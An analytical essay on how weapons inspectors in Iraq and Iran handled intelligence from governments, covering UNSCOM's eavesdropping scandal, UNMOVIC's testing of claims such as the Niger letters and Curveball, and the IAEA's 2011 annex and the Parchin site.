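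Kamel's defection the next month showed UNSCOM how much Iraq was hiding. Ekeus told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that his staff then began to design a system to catch the Iraqis in the act. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas circulated to a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, gives the fullest account of their work. In 1995 Ritter asked the Israelis for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry, and in 1996 Ekeus approved "special collection missions". Inspectors mapped the frequencies of Iraq's security units, recorded their coded traffic, and delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

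The recordings included warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were on their way, and orders to hide things. But the inspection was long over by the time anyone decoded them. Lippman and Gellman reported that the recordings were still useful for understanding how the concealment worked.

Ekeus later defended the eavesdropping, arguing that Resolution 687 let UNSCOM use sensors and that Iraq was itself bugging the inspectors. He also insisted that the operation was multinational and led by a country other than the United States.

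UNSCOM changed its inspections to fit the new method. Ritter sometimes took a team to a place where he expected to find nothing, to see how Iraq would respond. His inspectors noted number plates and when a guard picked up his radio, and UNSCOM compared these notes with intelligence from elsewhere. Ritter claims that the inspections proved Iraq was lying and revealed who was doing the hiding. He concedes that they found no weapons, and blames Iraqi guards who stopped his teams at gunpoint or kept them waiting for hours.

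The secrecy around this work made UNSCOM's inspections harder to defend politically. Ritter says that UNSCOM could not explain to the Security Council why it wanted to enter a particular building, because it did not trust the Russian, French and Chinese members to keep the information from Iraq. Iraq would call the inspection a provocation, and UNSCOM had little to say in reply. UNSCOM faced the same dilemma as a state that accuses another of violations but cannot present its evidence without endangering its sources. Ritter contrasted this with the case of VX, a nerve agent, where the evidence came from missile warhead fragments that inspectors had dug up. UNSCOM could present those fragments openly, and nobody could divert the discussion to how it had obtained them.

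### The American takeover

In March 1998 the United States took control of the eavesdropping. It replaced the portable scanners with hidden automatic equipment that sent Iraqi communications by satellite to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Before then, UNSCOM had relied on other countries' analysts, but it had made the recordings itself and could choose who received them.

Several reasons have been given for the change, and they could all be true. American officials said it was for safety, because Iraqi guards might have caught an inspector carrying a scanner. TIME magazine added that British analysts were tired of sifting through thousands of hours of conversation, 99% of it useless. Ritter said Washington pushed Britain and Israel out to keep the intelligence for itself. He also told Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that the British left because the Americans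 would not explain how they would use the data.

The United States let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. It excluded Ritter, who had built the operation, and officials cited his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly passed secrets to Israel.

Israeli analysts had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials suspected that the NSA was also slowing down the work to hide how good its system was. Their suspicions grew so strong that American officials arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and inspect the raw material. In July 1998 an Australian specialist arrived in Baghdad to operate the equipment. According to Ritter, the specialist told him within weeks that he was collecting a huge volume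 of data, had not heard whether any of it was useful, and doubted that the operation matched UNSCOM's purpose.

### The revelations of 1999

On 6 January 1999 the Boston Globe and the Washington Post reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The US government first denied having used UNSCOM's intelligence for its own ends, but within two days American officials had confirmed the interception. They said they had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government.

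Ekeus told Lynch that UN inspectors, not the United States, had run the programme. Ritter agreed that this was true under Ekeus, but said that the Americans had then "bullied their way in". Butler said it was "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans. He also said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

Ekeus and Ritter do not really contradict each other, since Ekeus left in 1997. Butler's denial is harder to accept because American officials described the takeover to the Washington Post, including their decision about who could see the results. Butler may have meant that he wanted the intelligence only for disarmament, which is different from denying that the takeover happened.

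Ritter and the American officials also disagreed about whether UNSCOM got anything back after the takeover. Ritter said UNSCOM had not received a single briefing by the time he resigned in August 1998. The officials said they had cut off only Ritter. He may not have known what Butler and Duelfer were seeing. But UNSCOM had no independent way to check that Washington was passing on everything relevant, so the officials' assurance is weak evidence too.

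Press accounts differed on the details. Vest and Madsen noted that the New York Times reported that a single CIA officer set up the equipment in Baghdad, whereas TIME reported that several agents of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, did so. Nearly all the sources were anonymous, and many had an interest in damaging or protecting Butler.

A second story, in the Washington Post on 2 March, was worse for the United States. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi industrial sites and equipment that sent the pictures to its Baghdad office. The Post reported that the American technicians who installed this equipment in 1996 had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explained that this was separate from the operation Ekeus had approved. UNSCOM did not know about it, and the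 Iraqi messages the operation intercepted had nothing to do with banned weapons. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied knowing of it. Ekeus said that such an undercover operation would have been "stupid beyond belief", but he was not certain that it had happened.

### Did Iraq bring it on itself?

American officials argued that Iraq was to blame for the overlap between disarmament and espionage, because it had the same units hide weapons and guard Saddam Hussein. Anyone eavesdropping on those units to learn about the weapons would also hear about his security.

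There is good evidence that the Iraqi organizations protecting Saddam also concealed weapons. According to TIME, Kamel told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization did both. Lippman and Gellman reported that both activities used the same encrypted radio frequencies. Ritter, by then a fierce critic of American policy, also accepted that the two overlapped. Ekeus says he raised the issue before the scandal broke, warning members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

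The overlap explains why UNSCOM had to eavesdrop on Saddam's guards, but it does not justify what governments did with the information the inspectors didn't need. Ritter told Lynch that when his team learned anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". He was more candid in his oral history. He had worked with Israeli, American and British experts to understand the Special Republican Guard, so those governments learned what he learned, and he thought it would be "extremely naive" to suppose it had no value to them. After March 1998, the NSA saw the material first. The US government wanted Saddam gone, and the CIA had backed a failed coup against him as recently as June 1996.

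The argument also assumes that the units were still hiding weapons. Guards at a presidential compound would radio their superiors when foreign inspectors arrived even if they were only protecting the president. American searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The papers at the chicken farm show that Iraq had concealed things, but some of what UNSCOM took for weapons concealment in its last years was probably the regime's effort to protect its leader.

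If the Washington Post's account is right, the hidden antenna operation cannot have supported UNSCOM, which neither knew about it nor received anything from it. That contradicts a White House spokesman's claim, reported in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

### The bombing and the end of UNSCOM

On 16 December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, citing Iraq's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. William Arkin, a defence analyst, obtained the list of 100 targets and described it in a Washington Post article, reproduced on the same web page as *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). Only 13 targets were facilities for missiles or for chemical or biological weapons. Another 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police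 offices and the barracks of individual guard battalions. The strikes hit the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, Saddam's secretary, whom Ritter had identified as the head of the concealment effort.

Arkin reported that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. Lynch found it unclear whether the intercepts also contributed, and officials conceded to TIME that the intercepts could provide details of possible targets but said that they had helped "only moderately". The folders are more troubling for inspectorates in general, because an inspectorate can decide not to intercept radio traffic, but any team that searches a building learns its layout. On similar grounds, Iran later accused the IAEA of spying.

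UNSCOM never went back to Iraq. Russia called for its abolition, and on 4 February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term, as Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported. The scandal was one of several causes. Iraq had already stopped inspections in August 1998, and the Security Council had been divided for years over whether to lift sanctions. The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM's defenders to answer Iraq's long-standing charge that the commission was an American tool.

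On 30 January the Security Council set up a panel to review Iraq's disarmament, under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel reported on 27 March that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes, and it recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. It also wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, and monitoring to serve no purpose beyond the Security Council's resolutions. It recommended that substantive intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors, though inspectors could still talk to the governments that supplied it to clarify what they had received.

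In December 1999 the Security Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA, became its head and kept to the rule that intelligence should pass only from governments to inspectors.

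The rule removed the most obvious way for a government to exploit inspectors, but it also ended the feedback that Kay had thought essential. An intelligence service that gets nothing in return has less reason to share what it knows, and in April 2000 Kay was already worried that UNMOVIC would not receive the kind of intelligence that had led him to the calutrons.

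## How did inspectors test the intelligence on Iraq in 2002 and 2003?

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years before agreeing to inspections in September 2002. Blix thought it agreed mainly because American forces were gathering in the region. Inspections began on 27 November and ended when the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, a day before the invasion. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA, which again handled nuclear inspections, carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The United States and Britain were sure that Iraq had kept banned weapons, and some of these inspections tested intelligence they had given the inspectors.

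### Who could see the intelligence

Under the United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC, governments could give intelligence only to Blix himself or to a small Office for Outside Information. The head of that office judged how useful the material was and could share anything sensitive only with Blix and the people Blix named. Intelligence was to pass only from governments to UNMOVIC, though UNMOVIC could tell governments what kind of information would help. Blix also stopped using the Gateway facility in Bahrain and sent his teams through Cyprus.

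Inspectors were supposed to receive intelligence from governments without sharing information in return, but in practice this one-way rule was applied loosely. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the war, that his staff "probably" let governments know whether their tips had led to anything. Some critics thought even a loose version of the rule was too strict. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, pointed out that inspectors who found suspicious equipment used to ask the supplier's government about it, and that governments could use such information to prosecute illegal exporters. Inspectors could hardly ask such a question without revealing what they had found.

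The rule could not prevent leaks either. Shortly before the war, an American official complained to Blix that he had not reported a drone and a device for spreading chemical weapons, both of which inspectors were already examining. The official put photographs on Blix's desk and refused to say where they came from. Blix assumed that somebody was leaking to Washington.

Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* described a different rule that probably did more to protect UNMOVIC's credibility: inspectors must base their reports only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. They could therefore use secret intelligence to choose which building to inspect, but not to support a finding against Iraq.

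Rod Barton, an Australian inspector, brought Blix what looked like a convincing case that Iraq still had anthrax. Part of the case relied on a CIA document that the Americans would not show to UNMOVIC, so Blix told the Council only that the anthrax might exist, and Iraq turned out not to have any.

### What was at the named sites

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC received about 100 tips about sites and had time to visit about 30 of them. Inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction on those visits. Britain contributed about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

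In January 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not shared 21 of its 105 high-value and moderate-value sites with inspectors, as Senator Carl Levin complained in the Congressional Record (2004). Its director, George Tenet, had written on 6 March 2003 that the agency had given inspectors detailed information on all of them. The 84 sites the CIA did share and Britain's 19 add up to roughly Blix's 100, if the two lists did not overlap much.

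The tips did lead to some finds. British intelligence pointed inspectors to the home of an Iraqi scientist, where they found about 2,000 pages, mainly on using lasers to enrich uranium. Iraq should have declared these papers, but they concerned its nuclear programme before 1991, and the inspectors learned nothing new from them. British intelligence also helped UNMOVIC discover rocket engines that Iraq had imported illegally, according to the Iraq Inquiry. At some other sites, inspectors found only conventional munitions.

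Blix gave conflicting accounts of a third find, some empty chemical warheads. In a 2004 talk reported by the IAEA, he listed them among the finds at sites identified through intelligence. In 2010 he said inspectors had found them on their own, at a site Iraq had declared. The later account is probably right, because in his February 2003 briefing he credited intelligence with the discovery of the scientist's papers but not of the warheads.

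British officials were rather pleased with the results of their tips. In February 2003 Sir Richard Dearlove, head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, had his office tell the prime minister's staff that few of the tips had led to anything, but that they accounted for two of UNMOVIC's three finds so far from more than 550 inspections. Blix was unimpressed, because the finds were only "fragments". British tips covering 19 sites had produced two finds, while hundreds of other inspections had produced one. The tips were therefore useful leads, but poor evidence that Iraq had the weapons Britain said it had.

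Blix wrote in *Disarming Iraq*, quoted in the New York Review of Books, that much of the intelligence was so misleading that "it was a blessing that we did not get more". That judgment seems too harsh for the tip about the scientist's house, which inspectors would otherwise have had little reason to search.

### The Niger letters

The inspectors also had to test claims about what Iraq was buying and building, including a claim that it had agreed to buy raw uranium from Niger. Blix was suspicious as soon as he heard this, because raw uranium needs a great deal of processing before it can be used in a bomb, and he saw no reason for Iraq to start with it.

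The claim relied partly on letters that supposedly recorded the deal. In October 2002 a journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome, according to a government paper released by the US Department of Justice. The State Department's intelligence bureau offered copies to the CIA that month, but the handover did not take place and the CIA did not press for it. In January 2003 the bureau warned the CIA twice that the letters might be forgeries. President George W. Bush nevertheless alluded to the uranium claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January.

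The IAEA had asked the United States for information on Iraqi attempts to buy uranium, but it received the letters only in February, about four months after the embassy did. The Americans warned the agency at the time that they had doubts about the letters, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

The IAEA then obtained correspondence from Niger's government and compared it with the letters, a check that anyone with the letters could have made. According to ElBaradei's account to the Security Council, reported by Voice of America, the format, contents and signatures showed that the letters were forged. Blix recalled that the agency needed less than a day. On 7 March ElBaradei announced that the documents were not authentic, and four days later the CIA wrote that it did not dispute this.

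It is unclear what source the delay protected. The CIA's memo attributes the documents to a foreign government, which may have wanted to keep its role quiet, but little remained secret once a journalist had copies.

The argument about Niger continued after the forgery was discovered. When Blix brought up the forgery at the Iraq Inquiry, the chairman, Sir John Chilcot, reminded him that an earlier British review had found that Britain had intelligence from several other sources about an Iraqi visit to Niger. Britain had not seen the forged letters when it made its assessment, so it saw no reason to change that assessment. ElBaradei had offered to examine any new evidence, but he depended on governments to provide it.

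### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had also tried to import high-strength aluminium tubes. The Bush administration said they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iraq said they were for rockets. Both uses call for a light tube that can take a lot of stress, so no one could tell from the order alone which explanation was true.

The IAEA did not need secret American evidence to investigate the tubes, because Iraq admitted trying to buy them and the two sides disagreed only about why. The agency was still investigating in mid-February, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that there was no indication Iraq had wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The agency's experts had concluded that they were for rockets.

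ElBaradei also reported that Iraq's efforts to buy the tubes had broken UN sanctions, as the Iraq Inquiry notes. But this was a much less serious charge than trying to build a bomb, which Bush had accused Iraq of doing in two major speeches, as Warrick (2003) pointed out in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*. According to Democracy Now!, US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the centrifuge claim at that same Council meeting, after ElBaradei had rejected it.

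### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks was much harder to test. It came mainly from one defector, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials knew by the code name Curveball. Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed on what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency in Washington. The agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. These reports could not corroborate one another because they all came from the same person.

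The CIA never had access to Curveball. According to the National Security Archive, when Margaret Henoch, a CIA manager, questioned his information, the Germans refused to certify it or to let the CIA see transcripts of their conversations with him. So American analysts could not question him or check whether the reports matched what he had said. UNMOVIC was in an even worse position, since it depended on what governments chose to pass on.

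German intelligence officials later told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans about Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. The officials said he had never claimed to have made biological weapons himself or to have seen anyone else make them. By then they had a strong motive to blame Washington, but their story fits their service's refusal to vouch for him.

Without access to the source, the inspectors looked for places where a mobile laboratory might stop to connect to water or power, and they inspected both declared and undeclared sites. They found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, as Blix told the Council on 7 March (CNN, 2003). Iraq supplied photographs of legitimate vehicles that might have been mistaken for the suspected laboratories. UNMOVIC also discussed road checkpoints and helicopter patrols with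 Iraqi officials.

None of this could disprove the claim, because a truck that was not at one site might be at another. In March 2003 Britain proposed six tests of Iraq's cooperation, one of which concerned the mobile laboratories. Blix asked the inquiry how Iraq could have complied when it had none to hand over.

### What Powell showed the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 Powell presented the American case to the Security Council. He played recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations and showed satellite photographs and drawings of the supposed mobile laboratories. The United States was using intelligence as public justification and was willing to let Iraq hear some of its intercepts to persuade other governments.

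Powell argued, among other things, that Iraq had been clearing out sites before inspectors arrived. He showed satellite images of a munitions depot with trucks that, according to American analysts, were there for chemical decontamination. Nine days later, Blix replied that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors to visit it. He added that the two images were taken several weeks apart, so any movement of munitions in between could easily have been routine. Blix could make this argument because Powell had shown the images and UNMOVIC knew the site.

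Nobody at the Council could examine Curveball in the same way, and the secrecy around him hid his weaknesses as a source even from the officials preparing the speech. According to the National Security Archive, State Department staff reviewing the draft did not know that CIA officers elsewhere were in an uproar about him.

According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The commission also wrote that analysts had replicated the mobile laboratories. But *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) describes an investigation by the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg, who found that nobody had built a replica. Apparently the analysts had prepared only the drawings that Powell showed.

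The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the intelligence agencies had got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. UNMOVIC had established that before the war, using data that Iraq supplied, and had begun destroying the missiles.

### Could few finds mean good concealment?

By March 2003 inspectors had refuted two American claims, about the Niger letters and the tubes, and had cast doubt on a third, about the trucks at the depot. But no rule required a government to withdraw a refuted claim or stop relying on its source. Blix thought London and Washington should have concluded from the failures at the named sites that their sources were poor. Instead, he noticed, both governments decided that inspections were useless just as Iraq was becoming more cooperative.

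British officials attributed the lack of finds to Iraqi concealment. Dearlove's update said that even where inspectors found no banned weapons, Iraq had often concealed something else, and that the inspections had "revealed the Iraqi game". British intelligence also believed that Iraq kept banned material in one place for no more than 24 hours, according to the Iraq Inquiry. John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that produced Britain's joint intelligence assessments, called the lack of chemical and biological finds disappointing but "not wholly unexpected", according to the Inquiry.

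In 2003 it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons. It had hidden its biological programme from UNSCOM for four years, and somebody had kept nuclear papers in a private house. Blix told the Security Council that June that the lack of finds could mean either that Iraq had destroyed its weapons or that it had hidden them well (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix 2003).

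Concealment can explain any number of empty sites, so a government that expects Iraq to hide its weapons successfully learns little when inspectors find nothing. Hiding them would also have required Iraq to stay ahead of the inspectors repeatedly, and Blix had told the Council in February that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew where they were going.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, first under David Kay and then under Charles Duelfer, both veterans of the 1990s inspections. It found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons, no mobile weapons laboratories and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Kay told Congress in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.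 The inspectors had found no such weapons at the named sites because the weapons did not exist.

The inspectors may not have been able to prove this before the war. The Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose scientists no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. UNMOVIC had been able to interview fewer than ten people without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. Its list of weapons Iraq could not account for was as long in March 2003 as in November 2002. When Iraq dug up the remains of bombs it said it had destroyed, inspectors could confirm that it had destroyed many of them, but not how much biological agent they had held. On 20 February, Blix told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he still thought Iraq had banned items, though his faith in the intelligence had weakened.

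The Survey Group's work also suggests that officials may look guilty because they are hiding proof that their weapons were destroyed. Blix recalled reading, though he said it needed checking, that Iraqi officials had buried the remains of their destroyed anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and did not dare to admit it because they feared his reaction.

UNMOVIC (2003) complained in a report to the Security Council that neither it nor the IAEA had received the Survey Group's interim report, and that it had seen only the public statement.

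## How did intelligence become the IAEA's 2011 case against Iran?

In mid-July 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence officials in Vienna showed the IAEA's leaders more than 1,000 pages of computer simulations and accounts of experiments, which they said came from a stolen Iranian laptop, the NZ Herald reported, citing the New York Times. These pages were the "alleged studies" documentation. An American official called them "strongly suggestive" of progress towards a weapon but not definitive, and sources close to the IAEA said the evidence was not clear-cut, according to Dawn.

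The papers described three projects. One was for making "green salt", or uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in producing both enriched uranium and uranium metal. Another tested high explosives. The third redesigned the nose of the Shahab 3, an Iranian ballistic missile, to hold a new payload. Each could have had a purpose other than a nuclear weapon, so the accusation depended heavily on showing that the three were connected.

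By one account, the person most at risk from the disclosure could no longer be protected. Intelligence officials told the Institute for Science and International Security, which published *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009), that an Iranian working for German intelligence had passed the files to his wife just before his arrest. She fled to Turkey and gave them to American officials, who assumed he was dead. If this is right, Iran knew it had a leak, but the files might still have led it to other people.

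### Showing Iran the documents

From 2005 onwards, the IAEA gave Iran technical information about all the allegations. It needed the supplier's permission to show Iran the documents themselves, and in 2006 it showed only those on green salt.

In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a work plan to settle the remaining questions about Iran's past. In the text that the Acronym Institute published, Iran called the alleged studies "politically motivated and baseless", and the agency promised to show Iran its documents on all three projects. But the agency needed permission to share them. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, explained that it received permission for the explosives papers only in early February 2008, and for the missile papers only in the middle of that month.

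On 22 February the agency complained in a report that Iran had not responded to the new information. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told AFP that 15 February "was too late" and that the agency should have shown Iran the documents two or three years earlier. A week was too short to investigate such a file, but Iran had known the substance of the charges since 2005 and, as ElBaradei pointed out, had long been reluctant to discuss them.

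Iran's experts then had three days to study the papers as slides. Iran complained, in a document that Iran Watch reproduces, that this seriously hampered its reply. In May 2008 it gave the agency a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names but mostly criticized the documents' form. It dismissed the material on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game". Iran could hardly have examined the documents' form thoroughly without the originals, but it did not need them to explain its own engineers' work with detonators, about which it said very little.

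In June 2008, ElBaradei asked the supplier to let the agency share the documents with Iran, except for sensitive ones that could help others build a bomb. He wanted to share papers that supposedly showed how the three projects were connected. The agency badly needed these because in May it had been unable to show Iran any link between the uranium work and the missile work. It later saw documents that made the connection, but Iran had already stopped discussing the subject in August 2008. In December 2012, ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, was still saying that the agency would share sensitive data with Iran "when appropriate", according to Al-Monitor.

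### Heinonen's briefing

Olli Heinonen, the head of the agency's safeguards department, presented the documents to member states on 25 February 2008, days after Iran had its first chance to see most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*, which drew on a participant's notes, he described studies for a large warhead that would explode about 600 yards above its target. He suggested that exploding at that height made sense only for a nuclear warhead, and said that several countries' intelligence agencies had supplied corroborating evidence.

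The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Briefings on Iran's Weaponization Work* (2008), attached an "echo chamber warning" to that last claim, presumably because intelligence agencies share information and can end up confirming one another's reports. He also noted that a newspaper had already reported the height of the explosion in March 2005. The dates did seem new. Britain's ambassador, Simon Smith, said that some of them went beyond 2003, when American intelligence believed Iran had stopped the work. Another diplomat could not tell whether a document from 2004 described continuing work or reviewed work already finished.

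Soltanieh was furious. He spoke for so long that Heinonen twice had to ask him to come to the point, according to diplomats cited in Space War's *Iran Lashes Out At IAEA As New Evidence Presented On Nuclear Activities*.

Heinonen's team had also analysed what the new payload could be, with help from experts whose governments had not supplied the information. They considered six possibilities: a nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional warhead, an electromagnetic pulse weapon, and a satellite. They compared each with features in the documents, such as the payload's size and weight, its multiple detonators, and a sketch of a test involving a 400-metre shaft. A satellite was implausible, for example, because the design had no way to release anything from the capsule. They concluded that only a nuclear warhead fitted.

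At a meeting in Tehran that May, Iranian officials agreed that the information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme. This concession left the two sides arguing mainly about whether the documents were genuine. The outside experts could not help resolve this, because they had assumed the documents were genuine and tested what followed from them.

### The dispute inside the agency

IPS's *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009) describes a deep division among IAEA staff between Heinonen's supporters and colleagues who doubted that the documents were authentic. A diplomatic source in Vienna told IPS that ElBaradei had never endorsed the documents, because they did not meet his standards of evidence.

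In September 2009 the Associated Press quoted from a 67-page internal agency paper, and the Institute for Science and International Security published further excerpts in October. The paper made much stronger claims than the agency had made to its members. Its drafters assessed that Iran had "sufficient information" to design and produce a workable nuclear device, but did not believe it could yet fit one to a missile with any confidence that it would work. The Institute cautioned that the paper was a working document by an unknown author and had been revised at least once.

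Some governments accused ElBaradei of keeping information from the Board. In his *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that September, he called the charge "politically motivated and totally baseless". He said the Board had received all the relevant information that the agency had "critically assessed" by its standard practices. This does not rule out that the agency had withheld a draft that had not yet passed that assessment, so he and his accusers may have been describing the same situation.

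In his last full report on the subject, in August 2009, the agency wrote that the documentation "appears to be generally consistent" and was detailed enough that Iran needed to address it, but did not call the documents credible.

### The 2011 annex

Amano took over in December 2009 and went further. On 8 November 2011 he sent the Board the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), with an annex on "possible military dimensions", the agency's term for signs that Iran's nuclear programme had included work on weapons. The annex covered twelve areas, from the programme's management to a warhead's firing system. It mostly concerned an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium until it can sustain a chain reaction.

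Before presenting the allegations, the agency spent five paragraphs arguing that its information was credible. It began with the alleged studies documentation, a set of reports, videos, drawings and letters that described complicated, connected work developing over time. The letters looked like the everyday correspondence of a real programme. The agency had met several times with the state that supplied the documentation to ask about the underlying sources and the state's forensic tests, but it mentioned no forensic tests of its own.

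More than ten other member states had also contributed. They provided records of purchases, payments and foreign travel, health and safety papers, and documents on making explosive components. The agency wrote that this information "tends to corroborate" the alleged studies and that it also covered activities well beyond them.

The agency then turned to evidence it had gathered itself from satellite images, published research, inspections and conversations with people involved. It had interviewed a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran centrifuge technology, who said that the network had also given Iran design information for a nuclear explosive. The agency had also met a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. It established through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996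 to about 2002, so it did not have to rely on any government's word that he had been there. He was ostensibly there to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, and his presence did not prove that he had worked on a bomb.

Finally, the agency wrote that Iran's own behaviour had tended to increase its concerns. Iran had acknowledged some of what was in the documents, but many of its answers were vague, late or contradictory. In late 2003 and early 2004, it had also cleared a site at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran that had once housed a physics research centre that came under suspicion.

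Because these sources agreed on technical content, people, organisations and dates, the agency found the information "to be, overall, credible". The word "overall" was understandable, since much of the evidence consisted of electronic files whose originals the agency had never seen. It could judge how well the evidence fit together better than it could vouch for any one page.

But the word "overall" hid differences in how well the claims were supported. The agency had examined some of the material directly, including records of experiments on recovering uranium from fluoride compounds. Other claims rested only on what a government had told it. The annex's wording often shows which is which, but the agency did not grade the claims, so a weak one could seem stronger because it appeared alongside a strong one. "Credible" also means less than "authentic" or "true". The agency thought forgery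 unlikely because the file was so large and complex, a judgement that critics dispute.

It is also hard to tell how independent the sources were. Curveball's reports on Iraq had shown that many reports can have one origin, and ten governments that exchange intelligence may have fewer than ten sources between them. The annex did not identify the governments, so outsiders could not check. The agency acknowledged that most of the details about the AMAD Plan, the name member states gave to Iran's weapons project, came from the alleged studies documentation, so the other governments' information supported an account drawn largely from one file.

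The case was weakest for the years after 2003. According to member states, senior Iranian officials abruptly halted the AMAD Plan late that year. The agency believed it understood the earlier work well, but it had less information about later work, and many of the details came from only one or two governments each. It nevertheless wrote that some activities "may still be ongoing".

### Parchin

The allegation about Parchin, a military complex, was the one inspectors had the best chance of checking on the ground, but Iran refused to let the agency visit in 2012. In the early 2000s a member state had alleged that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly together with nuclear material, and Iran had allowed two visits in 2005. Inspectors used satellite images to choose which areas to visit and found nothing relevant.

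Member states later told the agency that in 2000 Iran had installed a large explosives chamber in a different part of the complex and then put up a building around it.

 

The agency described the object as a large cylinder, and found commercial satellite images that were consistent with the reports. They also showed an earth bank between this building and its neighbour, which suggested that Iran expected explosions. A publication by the foreign expert helped the agency to confirm the cylinder's dimensions and that its designers meant it to contain blasts of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. That would suit hydrodynamic experiments, in which scientists use explosives to compress a mock bomb core, often of a substitute metal, and watch whether it collapses evenly. (Robert Kelley, the former IAEA official, has disputed the agency's reading of the chamber.)

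The agency described all this in the 2011 annex and first asked for access to the location in February 2012. Iran therefore had three months' public notice of what the inspectors would be looking for. After the request, satellite images appeared to show Iran shrouding the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls, and replacing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped and landscaped a wide area of ground.

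In September 2012 the Board called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent". The same words had preceded its demand for access in North Korea, but here they applied to cooperation in general. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no concrete results, and a new framework agreed in November 2013 dealt mostly with Iran's declared nuclear programme.

Inspectors finally gained access to Parchin through the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On 14 July 2015 Iran and the IAEA signed a Road-map for settling the old questions by the end of the year, with a separate arrangement for a visual check and environmental sampling at Parchin. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) says that the agency ensured the samples came from the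 right place and kept track of them afterwards, but does not say who took them.

Amano and his deputy for safeguards visited the building on 20 September 2015. They saw no chamber, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

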